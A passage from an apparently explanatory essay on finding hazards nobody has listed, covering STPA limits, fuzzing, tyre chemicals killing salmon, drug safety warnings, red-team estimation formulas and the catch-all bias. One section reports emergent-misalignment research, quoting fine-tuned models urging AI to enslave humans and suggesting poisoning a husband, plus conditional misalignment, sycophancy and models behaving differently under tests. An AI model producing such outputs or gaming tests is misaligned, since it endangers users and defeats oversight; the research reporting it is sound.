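The best evidence that this happens in practice comes from the warfarin service. Earlier investigations and interviews had identified communication with other health services, especially family doctors, as a central problem. Both teams largely left it off their lists because their diagram covered only work under the service's own control. They also largely overlooked the choice of blood-testing machine and whether the rooms were suitable, and neither team mentioned the safe handling of needles. The FMEA team did discuss whether patients understood their treatment,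 but left this off its list because it did not fit the structure of the exercise.

Mylius's analysis also has boundaries of this kind. It treats the internet as outside the system and leaves out the work before deployment, when the company designs and tests its safeguards. These limits are reasonable for a demonstration. But Mylius suggests that a safety case built on STPA can give people confidence that it has missed no causal factors, and STPA can justify that confidence only for factors that arise within the diagram.

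Modeling more of the system can expose more hazards. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compares ordinary STPA with a version that also models the development process and the individual machine-learning functions. The larger model revealed hazards that ordinary STPA had missed, but the analysis was more complex and took longer. Time is often short even for modest studies. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff at a children's hospital proposed 19 topics for FMEA and completed eight. They dropped seven of the other 11 for lack of time.

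The system also has no natural boundary. A developer could add its customers, then their suppliers, then rival models that buy from the same suppliers. Potts and colleagues recommend using several methods, recording issues that fall outside the boundary instead of rejecting them, and regularly reviewing whether the boundary should move. At the warfarin service, recording such issues would have kept the question of patients' understanding on the record, but it would not have captured the needles, which nobody in either workshop mentioned.

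## Testing and monitoring for harms no one has specified

Testers and investigators can get around the limits of an analyst's diagram by provoking or waiting for a sign that something is wrong, and only then looking for the cause. They need a wide range of inputs, a signal that responds to many kinds of trouble, and an investigation that produces a description other people can use. In the case of the runaway drug orders, a pharmacist puzzled by empty shelves could start such an investigation without any theory about AI.

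### Random characters and crashing programs

In *fuzzing*, software engineers feed a program random input to see whether it fails. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, trace the idea to a stormy night when one of them was working from home over a telephone line. The rain added stray characters to what he typed, and to his surprise they crashed several basic programs.

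The three then wrote a program that produces up to 100,000 random characters at a time, and tried it on 88 standard utilities, such as text editors and mail programs. Between 24% and 34% of the utilities crashed or hung on each of the six versions of the UNIX operating system that they tested widely. Some of these versions had already been through commercial testing. The three saved the input that caused each crash so that they could trace the crash to a mistake in the code.

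The testers who used fuzzing did not need to know what a program was for, because no program should crash. But they counted a run as a success whenever the program ended normally, whatever it printed, so a calculator that added two and two to get five would have passed. The crashes also came from common programming errors, one of which the Internet worm of 1988 had already exploited to break into computers. Fuzzing found many unknown instances of known kinds of mistake, which is useful but a smaller achievement than finding a new kind.

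### The salmon and the tyres

A better example of a new kind of hazard comes from the US Pacific Northwest, where adult coho salmon returning from the sea to spawn died after rainstorms. *Roadway Runoff Induced Acute Mortality in Juvenile Coho Salmon* says that people first recorded these deaths systematically in the 1990s, in urban streams with restored habitat. In the worst streams, more than 90% of the returning salmon could die in a year.

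Investigators first found that the deaths correlated with traffic, and later that they correlated with chemicals that wash out of tyre rubber. That still left more than 2,000 chemicals, according to the Encyclopedia of Puget Sound. The team separated the mixture into parts, tested which were toxic, and repeated the process on the toxic parts until it had isolated one deadly compound.

Nobody recognised the compound that was killing the coho salmon. One of the chemists then wondered whether it was related to a tyre ingredient rather than being an ingredient itself, according to Washington State University's *Tire-related chemical largely responsible for adult coho salmon deaths in urban streams* (2020). He searched a list of tyre chemicals for anything similar and found 6PPD, which manufacturers add because it reacts with ozone before the ozone can damage the rubber. One product of that reaction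 is 6PPD-quinone, the compound that was killing the fish. Tian et al. (2021), in *A ubiquitous tire rubber-derived chemical induces acute mortality in coho salmon*, also found it at toxic concentrations in road runoff and creeks along the West Coast.

A longer hazard list would probably not have helped. Manufacturers had used 6PPD since the 1960s, but 6PPD-quinone was "virtually unknown" until 2020, according to the Encyclopedia of Puget Sound's *Tires and toxics (6PPDQ)*. Testing every ingredient of a tyre would have covered 6PPD but not 6PPD-quinone. Even a routine test of 6PPD-quinone could easily have missed the danger, because the small fish that regulators commonly use are at least a hundred times less sensitive to it than coho salmon, according to *Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss*.

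People can discover a hazard that nobody has described, given a strong enough signal and a good enough laboratory. Here it took them about 25 years from the first systematic records, and the salmon kept dying in the meantime. They were also lucky that the hazard affected coho, a large fish that people care about. The closely related chum salmon showed no symptoms when researchers exposed both species to tyre particles. If the only sensitive animal had been an obscure insect, researchers might never have investigated the deaths.

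### New risks in approved medicines

Medicines give a rough idea of how often careful testing misses a serious hazard, which the fuzzing and salmon examples do not, because regulators approve medicines after formal trials and then keep monitoring them. In a 2017 study, Downing, Shah and colleagues followed more than 200 new medicines that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. Nearly a third later had a safety event, such as a new boxed warning on the label, according to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017).

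Most of the main trials behind such approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 5,000. If 1,000 patients take it in a trial, there is about an 82% chance that none of them will have liver failure. If a million people then take the drug, about 200 will, and their doctors' reports may lead the regulator to investigate.

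The share is higher for some groups of drugs. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found safety actions for 36 of the 52 new cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020. Half of those 36 had their first action within 2.2 years. Most of the actions were new warnings, and only two of the drugs left the market for safety reasons.

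These figures show that a product's own hazard list is often incomplete even after expensive, well-run tests, and that wider use can expose some of what is missing. They don't measure unnamed hazards in the full sense, because a new warning often means only that a known harm has been linked to another drug. Doctors knew about liver failure, for example, long before any of these drugs existed. The figures also leave out side effects that nobody has noticed yet.

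### How researchers found emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training an AI model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave in many others, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) recounts that they had not been looking for it.

Betley works at Truthful AI, a nonprofit that was studying how well language models can describe their own behaviour. The researchers *fine-tuned*, or trained further on a small dataset, models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. One dataset consisted of risky choices, such as preferring a 50% chance of $100 to a certain $50. The resulting model described itself as "risk-seeking", although its training examples never used words like "risk".

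Next the researchers fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for simple code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, and rated its code 15 out of 100 for security. When asked to rate its own alignment, roughly how well its aims fit with human values, it gave itself 40. This was odd enough that the researchers wondered whether the model really was misaligned.

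The computer scientist Anna Sztyber-Betley suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe, which it refused to give. The researchers then asked harmless questions, such as what it wished for and what to do when bored. It answered that AI should enslave humans, recommended taking expired medicine, and told a user who was tired of her husband to bake him muffins with antifreeze.

The fine-tuned GPT-4o passed the napalm question, which is the kind of test a developer builds for a listed hazard. But it gave misaligned answers to questions that weren't designed to test for a particular hazard, about 20% of the time on a set of eight and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did.

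*Emergent Misalignment*, a talk by the founder of Truthful AI (Evans, 2025), describes the comparisons the researchers then made to understand what they had found. A model fine-tuned on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight questions. The same was true of a model whose training examples had users ask for insecure code for a stated reason, such as a class. A *jailbroken* model, meaning one trained to accept harmful requests, behaved quite differently from the insecure-code model, which still refused most such requests.

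Results like this tend to look obvious afterwards, so before publishing, the team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various experimental results would be. The researchers rated the real ones "highly surprising", especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. Evans also reports the same misalignment in models that had never been trained to behave well. This counts against explaining it by an older idea, the "Waluigi effect", which holds that training a model to play a good character makes the opposite character easier to bring out. Emergent misalignment therefore looks much closer to an unnamed hazard than anything in the three reactor accidents.

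Once the effect had a name, other groups could look for it deliberately. Within months, researchers at Imperial College London got misaligned answers 40% of the time from models they had fine-tuned on bad medical or financial advice. The cause is less settled. *Position* (2026), a critique of research in this area, reports rates of 5.9% and 4.5% after fine-tuning on odd aesthetic and scatological preferences, with nothing malicious in the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect highly sensitive to seemingly minor features of the training data. The apparent correction of a misaligned model almost immediately after a few good examples turned out to depend largely on response length. Researchers can now test for the hazard, but they still have difficulty predicting which datasets will produce it.

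Evans ended his talk by asking whether researchers could predict such behaviour instead of discovering it by accident. A developer can't infer from one lucky find how often this kind of search succeeds, because nobody has counted the odd signals that other teams ignored or investigated without finding anything.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Two months later, on 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o. According to VentureBeat (2025), users soon reported that it was endorsing delusions and destructive ideas. This hazard already had a name, *sycophancy*, which is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI's guidelines for its models explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

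OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for answers users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The company had no release test for sycophancy, which makes this a known omission. Its general signals might still have caught the problem. One was an *A/B test*, in which a small number of users try the new model and the company compares their reactions with reactions to the old one. These users liked the new model, but approval is a poor way to detect flattery, because more severe flattery may win more approval.

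Another general signal did pick up the problem. OpenAI has experienced staff spend time with each new model before launch, and some said that this one "felt" slightly off. Their complaints were mostly about tone and style, and none explicitly named sycophancy. The company chose to rely on favourable numbers over this vague unease.

OpenAI now says that this was the wrong decision and that it will block launches because of such impressions, even when the metrics look good. The new policy is reasonable but could be expensive. The weight the testers' unease deserved depends on how often they had felt the same about updates that turned out to be harmless, which OpenAI does not report. A signal broad enough to respond to unnamed hazards will usually produce many false alarms, and managers who have seen many of them will be tempted to ignore later warnings.

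### Open-ended testing in the EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commits companies that sign it to open-ended testing. Some of their model tests must be done "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The requirement applies when a company is analysing risks it has already identified, and the open-ended testing is meant to improve understanding of "the systemic risk" in question. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends broader open-ended red-teaming, covering all kinds of risk and done by people inside and outside the company. Anything serious they find would go through several rounds of increasingly thorough review.

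The difference would matter more for some hazards than for others. Every signatory must assess loss of control, and a tester doing so might well ask a model what it thinks about humans and AI, so the Code's version could have revealed emergent misalignment. The drug orders fit none of the four compulsory risks. The Code would require open-ended testing for them only if the company had already identified some broader risk, such as harm to public health. Even then, a tester would have to think of running many copies together.

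The Code does provide a way to add unforeseen risks to the list. Companies must monitor their models after release and take account of what they learn when they next identify risks. Suggested monitoring methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and rewards for people who report flaws. Companies must also normally give independent evaluators free access to their models, including a version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they can delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days only in exceptional cases.

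### Signals that come too late or not at all

Finding a hazard by its effects works only if a signal appears, the harm up to that point is small enough to survive, and there is still time to respond. The sycophantic update met these conditions fairly well. OpenAI saw the problem about two days after completing the rollout and had restored the old model about two days after that, although with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, even a few days could have harmed some of them. Because OpenAI could undo the update, it did so while still working out the cause. Nobody could withdraw the world's tyres that quickly, so a response to the salmon deaths had to wait until chemists found the cause, and there is still no solution.

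Some hazards are silent. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, as might happen if bad examples slipped into a developer's training data. They asked the resulting models the usual eight questions, first plainly and then with an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python code:

| Model | Insecure code in the training mix | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, code format |
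|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

A tester who asked only the plain questions would have concluded that the mixture was nearly harmless. The original team made a similar mistake when it cleared the model trained on examples of users asking for insecure code for a class. Dubiński and colleagues tested a GPT-4.1 version of that model and found significant misalignment once the questions mentioned an educational purpose.

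A wider range of inputs can help here, since the formatting request is ordinary and some customer would eventually make it. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for poisonous fish dishes. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was for fishing. Few testers would think to ask about fishing, but millions of users might. A wider range of inputs helps less when a model recognises tests and behaves differently during them.

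Harms that take years to appear pose a different problem. Suppose children who learn to read with an AI tutor do well at eight but struggle to follow a long argument at fifteen. Schools would see the effect seven years after it began, when many other children had already used the tutor. Investigators would also have to separate the tutor's effect from those of phones, new curricula and other changes over those years. The trials behind most new medicines are too short to detect a harm this slow, and a developer that tests a model for a few weeks before release has even less chance of seeing it.

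Even a timely warning may be useless if the hazard is irreversible. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't recall the copies, even if monitoring later reveals a hazard. The EU Code therefore suggests withholding the weights at first and widening access gradually as monitoring results come in. There may be no warning at all for a hazard whose first visible effect is the catastrophe itself, such as the release of an engineered pathogen.

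The drug orders would cause a shortage that pharmacists would notice within days, in principle early enough for the company to suspend its model. But a pharmacist who runs out of an antibiotic calls the wholesaler, and the wholesaler has no reason to call an AI company. Someone would have to connect the shortage to the model before the end of the week.

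## Estimating how many hazards remain unfound

Open-ended testing produces a record of which hazards testers found and how often, and statisticians can use the repeats to estimate how many the testers missed. If almost every new report describes a familiar hazard, the testers have probably found most of what their method can find, but if many hazards were reported by only one tester, there are probably many more to find. Biologists estimate the number of unseen species this way, and software engineers have borrowed their formulas.

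### Kinds seen once and kinds seen twice

Suppose a developer's red team has written 200 reports, each about one hazard, and the reports cover 40 kinds of hazard. Twelve kinds appear in only one report, and six appear in exactly two.

To estimate the chance that the next report will describe a new kind, take one report out of the pile and check whether any of the other 199 describes the same hazard. For 12 of the 200 reports, none does. So 6% of the reports are new compared with all the rest, and the next report should have about the same chance of being new:

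chance of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n = 12 / 200 = 6%

Here f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of reports. The formula is called the *Good–Turing estimate*. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, largely credited it to Alan Turing. It requires a random sample but assumes almost nothing about how common the different kinds are.

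The developer may also want to know how many kinds are missing. The statistician Anne Chao devised a formula for this in 1984, now known as *Chao1*. With f₂ for the number of kinds seen twice,

missing kinds ≥ ((n − 1) / n) × f₁² / (2f₂) = (199 / 200) × 144 / 12 ≈ 12

The developer should therefore expect at least 52 kinds in total. A related formula predicts that the red team would find about eight of the missing 12 if it wrote another 200 reports.

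Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, explain why this is only a lower bound. The 6% chance is divided among all the missing kinds. Each kind seen once probably accounts for about 0.5% of all the reports the team might write. If each missing kind is as common as those seen once, there are 12 missing kinds. But unseen kinds are probably rarer than kinds seen once. If each missing kind accounts for only 0.05% of reports, there are 120, and the team cannot tell from the 200 reports which figure is right.

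Efron and Thisted (1976) also found only a lower bound when they estimated how many words Shakespeare knew but never used. His works contain 31,534 different words, of which 14,376 appear once and 4,343 appear twice. From these counts, Chao's formula gives at least about 24,000 more words. Efron and Thisted used more of the data and got at least 35,000, and they noted that no upper bound is possible. A developer can therefore use these formulas to show that its hazard list is badly incomplete, but not that it is nearly complete.

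### Two teams and their overlap

*Capture–recapture* uses the overlap between two searches. Biologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and later catch a second batch. If a third of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about a third of all the fish. *On the Versatility of Capture-Recapture Modeling* gives the formula and traces it to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who used it in 1786 to estimate the population of France:

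total ≈ (first catch × second catch) / number in both

Shebl and colleagues recruited two hospital teams, which each named 50 possible failures, with 17 in common. The formula gives a total of 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147. Together the teams had named 83, so about 64 remained unfound.

This estimate is probably too low. The formula works if the hazards one team found are no easier for the other team to find than the rest. But people with similar training tend to think of and overlook the same things. Both teams can miss a failure that is common on the wards, such as the omitted doses these teams overlooked, and the formula uses only their lists.

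Software companies have tried the method on *inspections*, in which several people look for defects in the same code or design. El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, explain that an estimate of the remaining defects can help a manager decide whether to order another inspection. However, *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* describes the method's known tendency to produce extreme under- and overestimates, and warns that managers may struggle to tell when to trust a result.

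### Species counts in software testing

The largest tests of these formulas outside biology come from fuzzing, which can involve millions of random inputs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treated each input as an animal and each path through the code as a species. Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL for a week on a widely used image-processing library.

After 12 hours AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had come up only once. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 7 in a million. AFL had caused no crashes, and a first crash would count as a new path, so the chance that the next input would cause one was at most the same. Testers who had found no crashes could previously report only that, but this method lets them estimate an upper limit on the chance that the next input will cause one.

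Böhme also estimated the total number of paths with Chao's formula. The estimates for the first day follow from the coverage figures he reports:

| Time | Paths found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 4,944 | About 6,400 |
| 24 hours | About 5,100 | About 5,200 |
| 7 days | 5,392 | 5,408 |

The estimate was too high after 12 hours and too low after 24, since AFL went on to find more than 5,200 paths. Both estimates were still within a fifth of the final one, which is good for a formula that uses so little information.

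Predictions of future progress were less reliable. Ten minutes into the run, AFL had executed 70.5% of the program's statements, and the formula predicted 71.7% after 15 minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3%. AFL keeps inputs that reach new code and builds on them, so one lucky input can lead it to a whole region of the program it hadn't reached before. Red-teamers work similarly. When someone finds a trick that gets past a model's training, others try variations on it, and they can produce a week of new reports after a month of familiar ones.

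Böhme and Liyanage (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that this kind of adaptation makes the standard estimates substantially too low. An engineer who wants to reach a chosen level of risk may have to test for orders of magnitude longer than the estimate suggests. (A model that searched for gaps in the tests would break the sampling assumptions much more badly.)

Estimates can also be too high when new kinds arrive in clusters. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) give an example in which one test input reaches a large unexplored part of a program and adds more than 1,000 pieces of code seen only once. After 100 inputs, the Good–Turing formula gives a probability of about 10, although a probability cannot exceed 1. They instead count the inputs that contain at least one thing seen only once, which reduced the typical error to a fifth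 of its previous size. The same correction applies to red teaming if some reports describe several hazards. If the 12 kinds seen once came from only seven reports, the chance that the next report contains anything new would be 7 in 200, or 3.5%.

Böhme's figures apply only to inputs that AFL can generate, whichever correction is used. The red team's 6% likewise covers only hazards that the team could report if it kept working the same way. If its members always test one copy of a model at a time, they cannot see the runaway drug orders, which need many copies. They could write 10,000 reports and bring both estimates down to zero without learning anything about that hazard.

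### What counts as one kind

Deciding whether two hazards are the same is much harder than deciding whether two beetles belong to the same species, and the answer can change the estimate a great deal. The two teams at the London warfarin service found 61 and 72 hazards. If only the 17 full matches count as the same hazard, capture–recapture gives a total of about 258, including 142 that neither team found. If the 11 partial matches count too, the total falls to about 157, including 52 that neither team found.

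*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies the method to AI by estimating how often a deployed system will face situations that its developers have seen too rarely to rely on its behaviour. The developers must first decide which differences between situations matter for reliability. If they divide situations finely, most will have too few examples, but a coarse division may group an unfamiliar situation with familiar ones.

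*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) puts an upper bound on the chance that a session with a model will reveal a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. The bound is "anytime-valid", so testers can check it as often as they like and stop whenever they choose without invalidating it. The researchers had a language model group the failures by a criterion based on mitigation. This makes sense for a developer, who mostly needs to know whether a new failure calls for a new fix, but it means that the bound's usefulness depends on how well the language model judges which failures belong together.

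The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of published lists of AI risks, shows how much the level of detail matters. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest version, which sorts 1,725 entries from 74 documents into 24 subdomains, such as fraud, environmental harm and overreliance on AI. The average document covers only eight subdomains, with a range of one to 20. Someone who relied on a single typical list would miss two-thirds of the subdomains, all of which somebody has already named. Only 7% of the documents cover risks from several AI systems interacting, the subdomain that includes the drug accident.

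It is harder to tell how many hazards are missing from all 74 documents. The repository's first version, in August 2024, had about 770 entries from 43 documents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), so the number of entries has more than doubled. Over roughly the same period, the number of subdomains rose only from 23 (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *Repository Updates*, 2024) to 24. The growth in entries suggests that researchers are still finding many new hazards, but the nearly constant number of subdomains suggests that they have found almost all of them.

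Neither the number of entries nor the number of subdomains reliably indicates how many hazards remain unfound. Many entries describe the same hazard in different words, so their number can grow without anyone discovering anything. The subdomains are broad enough to hold many hazards that nobody has described. AI welfare, the rarest subdomain that Slattery and colleagues mention, appears in two documents. If no subdomain appears in only one document, Chao's formula estimates that none is missing. But the researchers adjusted their categories to fit the published entries, so a hazard that none of the documents described could not have led them to add a category.

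### Lists that borrow from each other

These documents are also far from independent, because people who write about AI risk read each other's work. Slattery and colleagues found 13 of their first 43 documents by following citations to and from other documents.

Capture–recapture can greatly underestimate the number of unfound hazards when teams have read the same sources. Suppose a system has 150 hazards and two teams each find 50. If the teams work independently, they should have about 17 in common, and the method gives the right total. Now suppose both teams start with the same published list of 30 hazards, and each then independently finds 20 of the other 120. They will have the 30 in common and about three more. The formula gives a total of 50 × 50 / 33, or about 76. Since the teams have found 67 between them, they conclude that about nine hazards are missing, when 83 are.

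This can happen within a single red team too. In the example of 200 reports, suppose that other testers take an interest in nine of the 12 hazards seen once and file a second report on each. Three kinds have now appeared once and 15 twice. The estimated chance of a new kind falls from 6% to 1.4%, and the estimated number of missing kinds falls from 12 to less than one, although the team has learned nothing about what it has missed.

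Specialisation has the opposite effect. If one team consists of biologists and the other of computer-security experts, their lists will hardly overlap, and the formula will give an enormous total. A developer can reduce both problems by choosing teams with similar remits and keeping them apart until their lists are final, but it can't easily remove the influence of what both teams have already read.

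The formulas also assume that the set of hazards stays the same during the search. Biologists meet this assumption by leaving little time between catches, but AI developers update their models often. If a developer changes its model between the two teams' tests, some hazards will disappear and others will appear. The overlap between the teams' findings will shrink, and the estimate will describe neither version of the model.

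### From missing kinds to missing risk

The number of missing kinds of hazard does not measure how dangerous they are. The red team's 12 missing hazards might all be ways to make a model swear, or one of them might be the drug accident. The 6% does not measure danger either, because it depends on how often testers would come across a hazard, and a hazard that turns up in one report in 10,000 may kill more people than all the others together. Slattery and colleagues could not record the severity or likelihood of the entries in the MIT repository, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative covers severity in a separate survey of experts.

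Engineers have tried to estimate the missing risk directly, by comparing past risk assessments with what happened later. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) did this in a NASA-funded paper, *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*. For the Space Shuttle, they started from a risk model that analysts had updated after the *Challenger* and *Columbia* disasters. Other researchers had used this model to estimate the actual risk of each earlier flight, and put the risk of losing the crew on the first flight at 1 in 12. Benjamin and colleagues then recalculated the risk without what engineers had learned from the two disasters. Just before *Challenger*'s last flight, the risk estimated with that knowledge was about five times the risk estimated without it.

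Researchers compared failure rates early and late in each rocket programme with a long record. They also compared the number of reactor accidents with the forecast in the Reactor Safety Study.

| Programme | Total early risk divided by known risk |
|---|---|
| Delta rocket | About 1 |
| Atlas rocket | About 3 |
| Space Shuttle | About 5 |
| Nuclear reactors | 4 to 10 |
| Molniya and Soyuz rockets | About 10 |

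Delta did well because its engineers had built it from an older rocket, Thor, whose failures in five of its first ten launches exposed many of the problems. The Soviet rockets did badly, probably because their engineers worked under extreme time pressure.

Benjamin and colleagues use this history to recommend that analysts multiply the known risk by a *margin* and add the result to the known risk. The margin is about 1 for a new system that a careful organisation builds from familiar technology without much time pressure. It is about 4 if the technology is new, time is short and managers give cost or schedule at least as much weight as safety, and up to 9 in extreme cases. The margin is 0 only for a system that has flown at least 125 times and whose risk has levelled off.

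A frontier developer in a commercial race would probably need a margin between 4 and 9. The invented company, which calculated a yearly risk of 1% from its list, would then report 5% to 10%. The true risk in that example was 1.5%, so the margin would have been much too large, but nobody at the company could have known this. Using such a margin by default is still more defensible than adding nothing.

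The historical ratios have limitations, however. They mix hazards that nobody had described with hazards that engineers knew about but underrated, which is why the paper's title includes the word "underappreciated". They also cover only risks known at the time of the comparison. The reactor figure is based on only three accidents.

Multiplying by a margin has its own drawback, because the estimate falls whenever the listed risks do, even if the unlisted ones don't. Benjamin and colleagues argue that reducing known risks usually reduces unknown ones as well, though they acknowledge that a narrow fix doesn't. After *Columbia*, for instance, astronauts began inspecting the Shuttle in orbit for foam damage, and the same inspections could reveal damage from tiny meteoroids. But suppose the company halves its four listed risks with filters that do nothing about drug orders. With a margin of 4,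 its reported total falls from 5% to 2.5%, even though the unlisted hazard is as dangerous as before.

Benjamin and colleagues also found that the total risk of a launch vehicle typically halves after about 40 flights, because engineers fix each problem once it appears. AI developers fix problems too, but it is unclear how much of an old model's record should count towards its replacement's.

### A Bayesian model of an incomplete analysis

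Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, build the missing risk into the model itself. Wherever a fault tree lists the causes of a failure, they add one more entry for unknown causes. Nobody can calculate its probability from the parts below it, because it has none, so they work backward from a belief about the total. If known and unknown causes are independent,

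unknown = (total − known) / (1 − known)

In Everett and Dezfuli's example, the analysis gives a system a 10% chance of failing from known causes, while experience with similar systems suggests a total chance of about 30%. The chance of failure from unknown causes must then be about 0.2 / 0.9, or 22%. They use a range of values for each quantity instead of a single number, which gives an average of 23%.

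The analysis should also influence the estimate of total risk. A proposed *completeness factor* measures the share of the total risk that the analysis has captured. If analyses of this type usually capture about 30% of the risk, a known risk of 10% points to a total of about 33%, close to what experience suggested. If the analysis had found 20%, analysts would have had to raise their estimate of the total or conclude that this analysis was unusually thorough.

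The method is only as good as the belief about the total. Rocket engineers can base theirs on past launches. According to Everett and Dezfuli, the failure rates of launch vehicles have historically fallen no lower than about 1 in 200, so a new design is unlikely to do better than, say, 1 in 500. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes. Everett and Dezfuli go too far when they answer this kind of worry by saying that people with no belief about the total have no grounds for suspecting unknown causes at all. Stanford's examples from the history of science give a developer good grounds for thinking that its list is incomplete, but they don't show whether the completeness factor is 0.9 or 0.1.

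One advantage of the method is that it uses successes as evidence. A hundred safe flights barely change an ordinary risk assessment, but they are evidence against an unknown cause of frequent failures. If such a cause destroyed one rocket in 20, there would be less than a 1% chance of 100 safe flights in a row. If it destroyed one in 1,000, the chance would be about 90%. A developer whose model has run for a year without a catastrophe can similarly rule out unknown hazards that would cause one every month, but that year provides very little evidence about hazards that would cause one every 20 years.

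## The catch-all category and how people weigh it

Everett and Dezfuli's entry for unknown causes is a *catch-all category*, a line on the list that means "everything else". AI developers have no record of catastrophes to work back from, so a developer that wants a catch-all category has to judge its size directly, and people usually make it too small.

### Why a car won't start

The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published the classic experiment in 1978 and described it again in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). They asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and to divide them among the causes on a chart. The full chart had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) plus "all other problems". Two more groups each saw a chart with only three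 of the six. The instructions told every group that the main categories probably didn't cover all possibilities.

Students with the full chart assigned 19.5% to the starting system, 14.4% to ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to "other". With the first three branches removed from the chart, "other" should have risen to 46.8% to include their share, but it rose only to 14%.

| Group | Branches on the chart | Share given to "other" | Share that consistency required |
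|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | All six | 7.8% | |
| 29 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | All six | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics | Battery, fuel, engine | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Most of the missing share went to the branches that were still there. The battery, for example, went from 26.4% to 43.2%.

The students' error is partly excusable because the instructions described the branches as "major deficiencies", so someone who knew little about cars could reasonably conclude that a cause missing from the chart was rare. The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average and knew about ignition trouble without the chart. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as the students, which seems a little harsh, since on the same chart the mechanics made up for about 40% of the shortfall and the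 students 16%. With so few mechanics, though, the difference could be chance. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still adjusted too little.

In a second study, people who saw a shortened chart also thought the overall chance of a car failing to start was lower. This is the more worrying result for hazard lists, because a safety team that forgets a hazard may underestimate the total risk as well as the share that belongs under "everything else". Adding a catch-all line won't necessarily correct either mistake.

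### Spelling out the parts

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). On their account people judge descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some *support*, written s, which is roughly the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

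P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Spelling out the parts of a hypothesis, which psychologists call *unpacking*, usually increases its support, because each part reminds people of evidence they would otherwise have overlooked. Unpacking a competing hypothesis has the opposite effect. A hazard list unpacks the named hazards but not "everything else", so support theory predicts that people will give the catch-all too little weight.

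Redelmeier, Koehler, Liberman and Tversky tested the idea on doctors in 1995. When a list had two named diagnoses and "other", the doctors gave "other" a probability of 50%. When it named three more diagnoses, those three and the remaining "other" got 69% in total. Witteman, Renooij and Koele (2007), in *Medicine in words and numbers*, gave the same case to Dutch family doctors without requiring the answers to add up to 100%. The corresponding figure rose from 66% with the shorter list to an impossible 123% with the longer one. When each list is scaled down to total 100%, the Dutch figures are about 54% and 68%, close to the earlier ones. Requiring answers to add up to 100% therefore prevents impossible totals, but the wording of the list still affects the answers.

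*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* gives a rival explanation that doesn't involve forgetting. People imagine only a few cases, and because so small a sample is unreliable, they shift each answer towards 50%, which makes small probabilities too large. The excess grows with the number of options people judge. If M options cover every possibility, the answers should exceed 100% by (M − 2) × c, where c is the average answer people would give for something impossible.

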